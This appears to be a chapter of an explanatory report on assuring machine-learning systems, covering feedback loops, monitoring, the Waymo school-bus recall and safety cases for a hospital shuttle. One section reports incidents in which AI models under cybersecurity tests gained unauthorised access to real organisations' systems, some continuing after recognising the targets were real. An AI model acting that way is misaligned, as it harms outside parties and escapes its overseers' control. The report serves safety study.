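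The theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same distribution. This is doubtful for the shuttle, because pedestrians may take months to form habits. They could behave differently around the same software in its thirtieth week than in its first.

### Accurate predictions and worse outcomes for patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients, because of its side effects. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. The centre then treats only patients with a good predicted outcome, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit.

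The following invented figures show what happens to the model's score. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half.

| | Before: doctors treat everyone | After: doctors treat only slow-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
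| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUC goes up. Someone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

A calibration check would show that something had changed, because the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survive. But if the engineers treat this as ordinary drift and retrain the model, it will predict 20%, the doctors will keep withholding treatment, and the new prediction will be correct. The model is then performatively stable, and the calibration check no longer detects a problem.

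A fall in accuracy can also be a sign that the model is helping. Suppose 30% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment, and doctors use a model to give the high-risk group a drug that reduces the group's rate to 12%. If the groups are equal in size, the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.53 because the drug works. If a hospital withdrew the model for poor performance, more patients would have heart attacks. More generally, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated before and after deployment, it has been useless for treatment decisions. Either the decisions have not changed, or they have changed only for patients whom the treatment does not affect.

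These results come from proofs and a numerical experiment without patient data. The proofs cover a model with one yes-or-no feature, in a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In the experiment, harmful models kept or improved their AUC even without extreme treatment effects. Doctors do have prognostic scores for the use that van Amsterdam and colleagues worry about. In small cell lung cancer, such scores are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook futile treatment. The experiment cannot show how often these scores do harm.

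Withholding treatment also removes the evidence that could correct the model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that excludes some stem-cell transplant patients from ECMO (a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body) because their predicted survival is below 10%. If the technology improves, the hospital won't find out that these patients could now benefit, because none of them receive it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that learning suffers even when the prediction doesn't change the outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death appears to confirm the prediction even though nobody tested it.

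Routine monitoring may miss all of this. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, found that technical measures such as performance and drift get much more attention than responsible use. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European regulators' guidance on medical AI also focuses on predictive performance.

### When the system chooses its own data

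The radiotherapy model changes what happens to patients. A system can also distort the data about the world without changing the world itself. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses past data to predict where police will find crime, sends them there, and then learns from the crimes they find.

The simplest model in "Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" has two districts, one officer and an urn of red and black balls. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls represents the software's estimate of the red district's share of crime. If both districts have the same crime rate, the estimate can settle almost anywhere between 0% and 100%, and if the urn starts with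 one ball of each colour, every value in that range is equally likely. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second.

Ensign and colleagues then applied the model to Oakland, California. They used real counts of past incidents (609 and 379 in the two districts with the most) and estimates of drug use, and simulated the patrols and their discoveries. According to those estimates, the first district should get 56.7% of patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it. They also ran a separate simulation of PredPol, a commercial program, whose estimates varied widely between runs and did not settle on the right share. Their work builds on a study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, which also simulated what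 would happen if Oakland used PredPol. The two studies show how a runaway loop can arise, but neither observed one in a police force.

The proposed remedy is to discard a larger share of the records from the district with more patrols. Suppose 90 of 100 visits go to district A and 10 to district B, and officers have a 20% chance of finding a crime on each visit. They find about 18 crimes in A and 2 in B. If the software keeps each record with a probability equal to the *other* district's share of visits, it keeps on average 10% of the 18 and 90% of the 2, or 1.8 from each. The remedy worked in the simulations, where officers found crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues warn that it may not work if reporting is biased.

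The shuttle could have the same problem. Suppose it saves storage by keeping images for retraining only when the detector reports a person. If the detector misses 40 of 100 wheelchair users and 10 of 1,000 other people, wheelchair users make up 9.1% of the people the shuttle encounters but only 5.7% of those in the new training data. Retraining on these images could make the detector worse at finding the people it already misses most often.

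### Road users who learn how the shuttle behaves

Some people adapt deliberately. Perdomo and colleagues consider loan applicants who change their finances to get a better score. In models of this behaviour, each person weighs the benefits of a change against its drawbacks. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that performative prediction leaves out these motives and assumes only that behaviour changes smoothly with the model. But the motives are useful to consider on the hospital loop. Somebody who steps out in front of the shuttle saves a few seconds but risks being hit. If the shuttle becomes better at stopping, the risk falls and stepping out becomes more attractive.

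Part or all of a safety improvement can disappear this way. Suppose the engineers have the software wait for two images instead of five, so the shuttle can stop in 6 metres instead of 7.5. At first, three of the 200 daily encounters begin closer than 7.5 metres, and one of those begins closer than 6. The update should therefore reduce the encounters in which the shuttle cannot stop in time from three a day to one. But if people get used to the shorter stops, and 2% of encounters now begin within 6 metres, the shuttle cannot stop in time in four encounters a day, even though the detector may be right in all of them.

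People could also do the opposite and keep their distance from a shuttle that often brakes for no visible reason. The Las Vegas collision shows that people's expectations of how a shuttle will behave matter, but it happened on that shuttle's first day with passengers, so it is weak evidence of how those expectations change with experience.

### Many copies of one model

A model that works well in one vehicle can fail when many vehicles use it. Suppose 300 driverless taxis have the same route planner. The main road takes 20 minutes. A side street takes 10 minutes for up to 100 cars, plus a tenth of a minute for every additional car. An engineer who tests one taxi correctly finds that the side street is faster, but if all 300 taxis take it, the journey takes 30 minutes. If the planner then learns from that day's data, all 300 use the main road the next day. This leaves the side street empty,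 so they return to it the day after. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates between two answers forever.

Copies also tend to fail together. Suppose ten hospitals each have a shuttle that is out of service on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, three or more shuttles are out on the same day about once in 24 years. If they all run the same software and it causes every failure, all ten are out together three or four days a year. The average number of failures is the same, but a repair team that could cope with independent failures might not cope with ten at once.

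### The tests that reached real organisations

Testers can also be wrong about what a system can affect. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's AI models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems during tests. The models' task was to find hidden information in a fictional network, and Anthropic had told them that the environment was a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests. Anthropic found the incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

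Much of the hazard came from the test environment. Without the open connection, no outside organisation would have been affected, whatever the models did. Anthropic accepts that it and its partner could have checked the connections beforehand and monitored the tests as they ran. The instructions also did not limit where the models could search.

The models' conduct also mattered, because three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. One identified the system as real in all four of its runs and continued. Another considered the possibility but again concluded that it was in a simulation. The third stopped, but only after gaining access. If the first model had also stopped, it would have done less damage, even in the same faulty environment.

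In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't act as their developers intend. Its September follow-up was more critical of the models. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that Anthropic blamed "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". The two accounts are compatible, since the open connection explains how the models could reach real systems and their reasoning helps explain why some of them carried on. But these cases don't show precisely how much each factor contributed, because each model faced a different scenario, and Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from the comparison. A better test would give every model the same scenario in a sealed environment, with convincing signs that the target is real, and vary whether the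 models are told they have no internet access.

The September follow-up, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. The model tried eight times to abandon the task before the harmful actions but could not exit, according to SC Media. The lack of a working exit is another fault in the environment. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, has an agreement to investigate for an initial eight weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Its findings will matter because most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic, whose own models and tests are in question.

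*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents are hard to test because conventional tests assume a stable, controlled environment, while an agent's behaviour depends on outside services, changing data and people's responses. Of the 262 papers it classifies, 105 are mainly about evaluating behaviour and only 14 are mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time. These counts do not measure how good the methods are.

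### What an assessor can do

An assessor can begin with a causal diagram, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. For the radiotherapy model, one path runs from tumour growth to prediction, treatment and survival, and another runs directly from tumour growth to survival. Because the first path includes the prediction, the model's accuracy after deployment partly reflects its own influence. Another arrow runs from treatment to the records used for retraining, which carries that influence into the next model. If the analysts have done an STPA, they can take many of these arrows from its control structure.

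*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) uses such a diagram and treats deployment as an intervention. It assumes that a model affects a person's outcome only through the prediction about that person. That assumption is reasonable for radiotherapy, but people on the hospital loop also respond to how they have seen the shuttle behave around others.

The next step is to find out what would have happened without the system. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers give some caregivers, chosen at random, access to the model and then compare outcomes for all patients of caregivers with and without access. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier, but other policies may have changed in the meantime. Alternating weeks of shuttle and minibus on the loop would not work well, because people would carry habits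 from one vehicle over to the other. Comparing several hospitals with and without shuttles would avoid this.

A staged release limits the harm while evidence accumulates, but early stages can miss effects that depend on scale. The side street takes 10 minutes whether 30 or 100 of the 300 taxis use the new planner while the rest stay on the main road. The traffic jam appears only in a later stage, so the operator should increase the numbers gradually and decide in advance what result would halt the release. Each stage must also last long enough for people to adapt. Two weeks of good results on the loop would not be enough if pedestrians take three months to change how they cross.

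Finally, the assessor needs measures of outcome that the system's own predictions do not distort.

| System | Measure that the system can distort | Better measure |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy model | AUC after deployment | Six-month survival in each tumour group, treated or not |
| Patrol software | Crimes found where it sends officers | Crimes found on randomly chosen patrols |
| Shuttle | Errors in images that the detector selected | Distances at which people step out, from a separate scanner |
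| AI agents under test | The agents' own accounts of what they reached | Independent logs of all outside connections |

Such measures can need a lot of data. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 80 patients with fast-growing tumours in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 40% to 20%. It needs about 1,500 in each group to detect a fall from 40% to 35%. That number roughly doubles if each doctor contributes 20 patients whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.05. A centre that sees 100 such patients a year would take about sixty years to complete this larger trial alone, so it would have to pool its results with other hospitals.

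## Monitoring and updating the system after deployment

Before launch, the shuttle's engineers can rely only on tests, simulations and assumptions. Once the shuttle is in service, they can compare these with what happens on the loop. However, the earliest measurements are the least informative about danger, and injuries, which are the most informative, come too late for the engineers to prevent them.

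### What to watch

In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues suggest going through the safety case and monitoring every condition whose change would invalidate it. For example, if engineers trained a speech recogniser on adult voices, they need a monitor that detects children's voices. The shuttle's safety case assumes a certain mix of weather, about 200 encounters a day and a supervisor who catches 95% of the detector's misses, so the hospital has to track all three. The table is ordered from the component outwards to harm.

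| What to watch | How soon it signals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as brightness and the share of encounters in glare | Within a day | Concept shift |
| Outputs, such as how many people the detector reports | Within a day | Whether a fall means fewer people or more misses |
| Labelled errors | Days or weeks, once people have checked the recordings | Encounters that nobody records or can judge |
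| Near misses, such as hard braking | The same day, but there are few of them | People who save themselves by jumping clear |
| Human interventions, such as the supervisor braking | At once | People whom the supervisor missed too |
| Harm | Months | Dangers that have not yet hurt anyone |

Changes in inputs are quick to measure but often harmless. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) altered images of handwritten digits in several ways and gave them to a network trained on clean ones. Only shifting the digit's position consistently harmed the network's accuracy, though to a person it looks like the mildest change. Operators still watch inputs and outputs because, as Naveed and colleagues note, correct labels are often unavailable while a system is running.

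Engineers can also check some outputs without labels. Picardi and colleagues suggest comparing sensors that observe the same objects, or looking for physically impossible results, such as a pedestrian who vanishes between two video frames. Engineers can also check outputs against a map. If the map places a car on a British motorway and the classifier outputs a 30 mph limit, it has probably misread the sign.

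Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, recommends counting anomalies and near misses because they can reveal new kinds of failure before anyone is hurt. Near misses are easiest to count for known hazards, where designers can define a safety margin and install sensors to detect when the system enters it. He gives a harder case, in which a pedestrian sees a car coming and jumps out of the way. The car's log shows no problem because the car kept the required two metres' distance. To find such cases, engineers have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not jumped, and Dietterich thinks AI still needs methods for this. The shuttle's engineers could make a rough start by replaying each recording with the person continuing at their earlier speed.

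The number of interventions depends on the supervisor as well as the detector. If supervisors come to trust the shuttle and brake less often, that number falls and the service appears to be getting safer.

Harm takes longer to reveal a problem than any other monitoring signal. In winter, if the supervisor fails to catch 5% of the detector's misses, nobody brakes in time about once every nine days. If one in ten of these encounters causes an injury, the first injury comes after about three months on average, whereas labelled errors could reveal the problem in the first week.

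The quick signals are therefore most useful for deciding what to examine next. When the share of encounters in glare rises, the hospital can have people label recordings of those encounters the same evening. It should also keep labelling a random sample, because a sample of only difficult cases would exaggerate the overall miss rate.

### An alarm rule for the shuttle

The hospital could raise an alarm if the detector misses six or more people in 1,000 labelled encounters, which is five days of service. If misses are rare and independent, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of m misses, the probability of exactly k is

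P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

At the miss rate the engineers expect from their test, 0.185%, m is 1.85 and the chance of six or more misses is about 1.2%. At the winter rate of 1.16%, m is 11.6 and the chance is about 97%. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but more missed ones, and a lower threshold would do the opposite.

| Alarm at | Chance at 0.185% (false alarm) | Chance at 0.37% | Chance at 1.16% |
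|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more misses | 4.0% | 31% | 99% |
| 6 or more | 1.2% | 17% | 97% |
| 7 or more | 0.3% | 8% | 94% |

The rule detects the winter problem reliably, but it triggers only 17% of the time if the miss rate merely doubles. It also relies on misses being independent. If they always came in pairs, perhaps because people cross together, the false-alarm rate would rise to nearly 7%.

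### Late and missing labels

If labelling takes two weeks, the alarm comes on day 19 instead of day 5. By then, an average of about 2.2 encounters have occurred in which nobody braked in time, compared with 0.6 by day 5. The hospital may need a restriction, such as a lower speed in glare, while it waits for the labels.

Suppose instead that the hospital can label only a random quarter of the encounters. Five days then yield 250 labels, and a threshold of six detects the winter problem only 7% of the time. Lowering the threshold to three restores the false-alarm rate of 1.2%, but the rule still detects the problem only 55% of the time. The hospital could keep the original rule by waiting 20 days for 1,000 labels, but the warning would come later.

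Missing labels cause more harm when the conditions that lead to misses also make recordings hard to judge. In 1,000 winter encounters, about 10 of the 11.6 expected misses happen in low sun on snow. If reviewers discard all recordings made in those conditions because they cannot tell what they show, 800 encounters remain, with an average of 1.6 misses. The chance of an alarm is then 0.6%, lower than when nothing is wrong. Reviewers should therefore report how many recordings they could not judge, and in what conditions.

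*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the missing labels with a second model's estimate of the first model's errors. This works only as long as the second model stays accurate after the shift, which nobody can confirm without labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a second model's predictions with some true labels. On the shuttle, a second model might estimate that the detector missed 9 people in 1,000 encounters, or 0.9%. If reviewers check a random 200 of these encounters and find 3 misses where the second model estimated 2, they add the difference, 0.5%, for a corrected estimate of 1.4%. The correction is very uncertain with so few checks.

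### Why repeated checks need a sequential test

A false-alarm rate of 1.2% applies to a single check. If the hospital checks every five days, it makes 73 checks a year, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.988⁷³, or about 59%. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed the problem in a simulation, using a standard test with a 10% false-alarm rate. The rate held when they ran the test once, but when they repeated it as new data arrived, the share of runs with at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%. Engineers can make each check stricter, but the usual corrections treat the checks as unrelated, which delays detection of a real problem.

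A sequential test accounts for repeated checking from the start. Abraham Wald's classic test compares two known miss rates, which for the shuttle are 0.185% and 1.16%. The evidence starts at 1. Each miss multiplies it by 1.16/0.185, or 6.27, and each detected person multiplies it by 98.84/99.815, or 0.990. The hospital raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 100, for example after three misses in the first 90 encounters or four in the first 280. If the miss rate is still 0.185%, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 1%, however often the hospital checks. If the rate is 1.16% from the start, the alarm comes after two or three days on average.

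In practice, nobody knows the new miss rate in advance, and it may keep changing. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas does not require it. From the original test data, engineers calculate an upper bound U on the old error rate. As labels arrive, they update a lower bound L on the average error rate since monitoring began. They raise an alarm when

L > U + ε,

where ε is the largest increase they are willing to ignore. L is constructed to remain valid at every moment at once, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. The method also works if labels arrive late.

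Because L concerns an average over the whole period, a long good record can hide a recent problem. After 180 days at 0.185%, it would take 51 days at the winter rate to push the average above 0.4%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard remedy: keep starting new tests and raise an alarm when any of them triggers. If the hospital starts one test each day, each with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 days. The hospital can no longer guarantee that it will probably never have a false alarm, but it notices changes sooner.

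### The Epic sepsis model

A supplier's test results do not replace monitoring where the system is used. In a 2021 external validation published in JAMA Internal Medicine, for example, Andrew Wong and others tested the Epic Sepsis Model on records from the University of Michigan's hospital and found that most of its alerts were false. They measured an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The comparison does not establish that distributional shift caused the difference, because Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic.

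A clearer case of shift came in April 2020, when the same hospital switched off the model's alerts because COVID-19 had changed its patient population and the model was raising too many alerts. In October 2022, STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. Epic changed its definition of sepsis and recommended that hospitals train the new version on their own patients' data before using it.

Later work also raised doubts about how to score the original model. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and others reported in NEJM AI that it ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 53% of the time when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model may therefore have been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and a hospital that monitored only the first figure would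 have overrated it as an early warning.

### Why retraining can void earlier evidence

Developers can retrain the component when monitoring reveals a problem, but this produces a new model. Picardi and colleagues warn that nobody may be able to predict how even a small change in the data will affect it, so test results from the shuttle's old detector may not apply to the retrained one.

A retrained detector can have a better overall score and still miss people whom the old one found. Suppose the old detector misses 18 people in 10,000 stored encounters and the retrained one misses 12. If the old detector found 8 of those 12, the update has introduced 8 new failures, and all 8 could involve wheelchair users. Engineers should therefore compare the two detectors case by case.

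Retraining the detector also affects parts of the system that nobody has changed. The out-of-distribution monitor may rely on the old detector's features. Supervisors have learned where the old detector tends to fail, so their 5% failure rate may not hold for the new detector's misses.

Picardi and colleagues write that under current practice, engineers would repeat the whole assurance process and write a new safety case after each retraining. They propose "transfer assurance" to reduce this work. In the first stage, engineers build the component and its safety case using AMLAS, and derive monitors from the assumptions. In the second, when a monitor raises an alarm or a developer proposes a change, people assess the effect on the safety case. They may decide to restrict the service instead of retraining. For instance, if the hospital suspends the shuttle in glare, the detector stays the same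 and the evidence for other conditions still applies. If the engineers retrain, they repeat only the affected parts of AMLAS in the third stage, then update the safety case and the monitors.

The idea comes from transfer learning, in which engineers freeze some of a network's layers and retrain the others. The analogy is limited because the detector's output depends on all its layers, so freezing most of them doesn't preserve its test results, although checks on the old images' labels remain valid. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for assuring part of an incrementally trained model, and no guidance on when to collect new data rather than restrict the service.

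### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek approval for future changes through a predetermined change control plan. Under its final guidance of December 2024, a plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan as part of the device's approval, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan.

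A similar plan for the shuttle might permit retraining on new images from weather already in its domain, provided that the new detector meets the miss limit in every condition and engineers test it with the supervisor. Extending the service to fog would need a new assessment. Such a plan makes frequent updates practical and commits the manufacturer to its tests before the results are known. But it can still allow a harmful update if it omits the test that would have revealed the harm.

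### Monitoring duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty for high-risk systems. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the developer, to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, following a written plan. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if somebody has died. The limit is two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under Article 26, organisations that use a system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

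The Act also treats changes much as the FDA does. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but for systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified at the initial assessment do not count as substantial.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act leaves most requirements for type-approved road vehicles to separate vehicle legislation.

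### The Waymo school-bus recall

A software update at Waymo made an existing feature hazardous. The company's cars were already designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, attributes the hazard to a release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Testing the predictions alone might not have revealed this, because the hazard arose from how the car acted on them.

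Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's field monitoring detected an event that the company later identified as the first of its kind. A media report that a Waymo car had driven around a school bus in Atlanta, also on 22 September, prompted NHTSA to open an evaluation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and describes earlier incidents of the same kind as highly likely. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule. It reported that every affected car had received the fix by 17 November.

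A week later, NHTSA official Topka (2025) wrote to Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asking about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented and whether the company had an appropriate fix. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December and linked 12 citations to the fault.

CBS News reported that Waymo received at least four more violations in Austin between the fix and late January 2026. On 12 January, a car drove on after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, so correcting how the car weighs the risk of blocking a bus may not have been enough.

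In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will also look for the causes of those later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

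The query is not a finding that the fix failed. The fault was in service for about two months before the fix, and about a year has passed since. If there had been 12 incidents in those two months and 20 in the year after, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell from 6 to 1.7. A proper comparison also needs the number of school buses the cars met in each period.

Waymo's reply is evidence of improvement, because eight months without a citation would be very unlikely at the previous autumn's rate of 12 in about seven weeks, even allowing for the summer holidays. But citations are an incomplete measure, since the first known event did not lead to one. The violations between November and March also suggest that any improvement since then may be due more to later changes than to the original fix.

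The query was still open on 20 November 2026, when The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported two more recalls. One concerns junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand, and Waymo completed the update for it on 6 November. The other concerns cars entering closed freeway lanes. California had barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after several drove into active construction zones, and the company has stopped using freeways across the United States while it works on a fix.

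## Building the safety case and judging it

By now the hospital has a hazard analysis, test results, a run-time monitor, supervisors and a plan for updates. A safety case arranges this material into an argument that somebody outside the project can check. Regulators and standards bodies already recommend such cases for infusion pumps, railway electronics and radioactive waste, as *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes. Somebody has to check these cases because the shuttle's engineers, for example, can write one in which every test figure is correct but the conclusion is false.

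### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector misses at most 0.2% of people". Evidence is something that people can inspect, such as a test record. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as the rule that connects the two. The argument is the easiest part to leave out, but a test record from last summer supports a claim about this winter only if somebody explains why the results should still apply.

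Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing the safety case as a chart. Rectangles hold the claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms hold strategies for dividing a claim into smaller ones, for example by hazard. Circles at the bottom hold the evidence. Arrows with solid heads point from each claim down to whatever supports it. Arrows with hollow heads point sideways to the context, such as the operational domain, and to assumptions, which nothing in the chart supports. A diamond under a claim means the engineers have not yet supported it.

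For each solid arrowhead, a reviewer has to judge whether the items below are true and whether they would be enough to establish the claim above. The notation shows where these judgements are needed, but a neat chart can still contain a weak argument.

### From the detector to the shuttle

Suppose engineers have used AMLAS to build a complete argument that the detector misses at most 0.2% of people. To use this component argument in the shuttle's safety case, they must check that it and the system argument both define the miss rate per encounter, not per image, and cover the same conditions. The system argument must also show that every assumption in the component argument holds. If the detector's engineers assumed a clean lens, the shuttle's safety case needs a claim that somebody cleans it, with inspection records as evidence. Without that claim, both arguments can look complete even though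 nobody is responsible for cleaning the lens.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers this upper part of the argument. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as an iterative method with eight stages, for systems in complex but known domains. Engineers justify their description of the operating context, look for hazardous scenarios in it and decide how the system can operate safely. They then set requirements for the system, justify its design, deal with failures, plan for the system leaving its operating context and verify the result.

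For the shuttle, SACE adds the brakes, the supervisor and what happens if fog comes down when the shuttle is halfway round the loop. An argument about the detector would not cover the fog, because the detector has no requirement to meet outside its domain. SCSC similarly divides its objectives into levels. They mostly concern preventing faults in a computation at the lowest level, tolerating those faults at the next, and what the whole platform should and should not do at the top.

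*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is broader still, covering AI of any capability, from a narrow detector to a frontier model. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The approach keeps established principles such as sensitivity to context and effort in proportion to risk. "Balanced" means the case treats safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. The hospital's limit is an average over everybody, so the shuttle could meet it even if most of the people it failed to respond to used wheelchairs. A BIG case would have to address how the risk is distributed across different groups of people.

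UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires the developer to write a safety case and have it independently assessed. It lists many hazards and pitfalls for the developer to consider, but does not prescribe a design or an acceptable miss rate. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, it also has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the case still holds. In their example, the critical claim is that a car will not hit pedestrians, and the indicator counts how often it passes within a metre of one. A useful indicator for the shuttle would be the share of encounters in low sun on snow. If the case assumes 1%, the hospital expects two a day. In winter it would see 40 a day, and would know long before anyone was hurt that the assumption was wrong.

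### A short case for the shuttle

The engineers' first draft might look like this.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The shuttle is acceptably safe on the hospital loop, within its operational domain | The claims below |
| Nobody responds to a person in at most 0.01% of encounters | The detector and supervisor claims |
| The detector misses at most 0.2% of people | Test result: 0.185% |
| The supervisor fails to catch at most 5% of the detector's misses | None: an assumption |
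| The shuttle stops within 7.5 metres of where it was when a person came into view | Braking tests |
| The shuttle does not block ambulances or throw passengers off their feet | None yet |

The last row means the case is unfinished, but the argument about people in the shuttle's path looks complete. The test result is within the detector's limit, and 0.185% × 5% is about 0.009%, just inside the hospital's limit of 0.01%. A reviewer can change the assumed weather and supervisor failure rate to see whether the conclusion still holds.

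| Detector's miss rate | Supervisor fails on 5% of misses | Supervisor fails on 40% of misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.185% (the test's mix of weather) | 0.009% | 0.074% |
| 1.16% (the winter mix) | 0.058% | 0.464% |

Only one of the four results is within the limit. In winter, the detector's miss rate is almost six times the 0.2% allowed, so the claim about it is false. The claim assumes that low sun on snow accounts for only 1% of encounters. The draft does not state this assumption, because the engineers reported one overall miss rate without the mix of weather it was based on. Supervisors could make up for the detector only if they failed on no more than 0.86% of its misses.

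The supervisor's 5% is at least clearly an assumption, but nobody has measured it. If the true figure is 40%, the shuttle exceeds the limit sevenfold even in the same mix of weather as the test.

The test result is also weaker evidence than the 0.185% miss rate suggests. If that rate comes from 37 misses in 20,000 encounters, its upper 95% bound is about 0.24%, which is above the detector's limit.

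Finally, the draft needs a separate claim that the shuttle can stop in time. In three of the 200 daily encounters, somebody steps out too close for it to do so, even if the detector finds them and the software brakes. The draft would count these encounters as successes. To make the new claim true, the engineers will probably need to lower the shuttle's speed near the crossings.

### Repairing the case

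The simplest fix for winter is to narrow the operating domain. Suspending the service when the sun is low and there is snow on the ground lowers the detector's miss rate to 0.2%, but this leaves no margin, and the safety case then depends on the hospital actually stopping the service. If one in twenty encounters in glare still happens, and the supervisor fails on 40% of the misses there, the total rises to about 0.035%. The stopping rule therefore needs its own evidence. It can use a clock to determine the sun's height and a daily check for snow, so it need not depend on the shuttle's camera.

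Another repair is an independent brake, such as the laser scanner that stops the shuttle for any object. In glare, the scanner and the detector both miss the same person between 0.1% and 2% of the time, depending on how closely their failures are related. Since glare accounts for a fifth of winter encounters and the supervisor may fail on 40% of those shared misses, glare adds between 0.008% and 0.16% to the total. The upper figure is 16 times the hospital's whole limit. The engineers cannot use the scanner to justify running the shuttle in glare until they have evidence about which figure is closer.

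New evidence can support a claim that is true but unsupported, but it cannot make a false claim true. Planted misses in clear weather and rain might confirm the supervisor's 5% failure rate in those conditions. If supervisors fail on 40% of misses in glare, a better experiment will only measure that rate more precisely.

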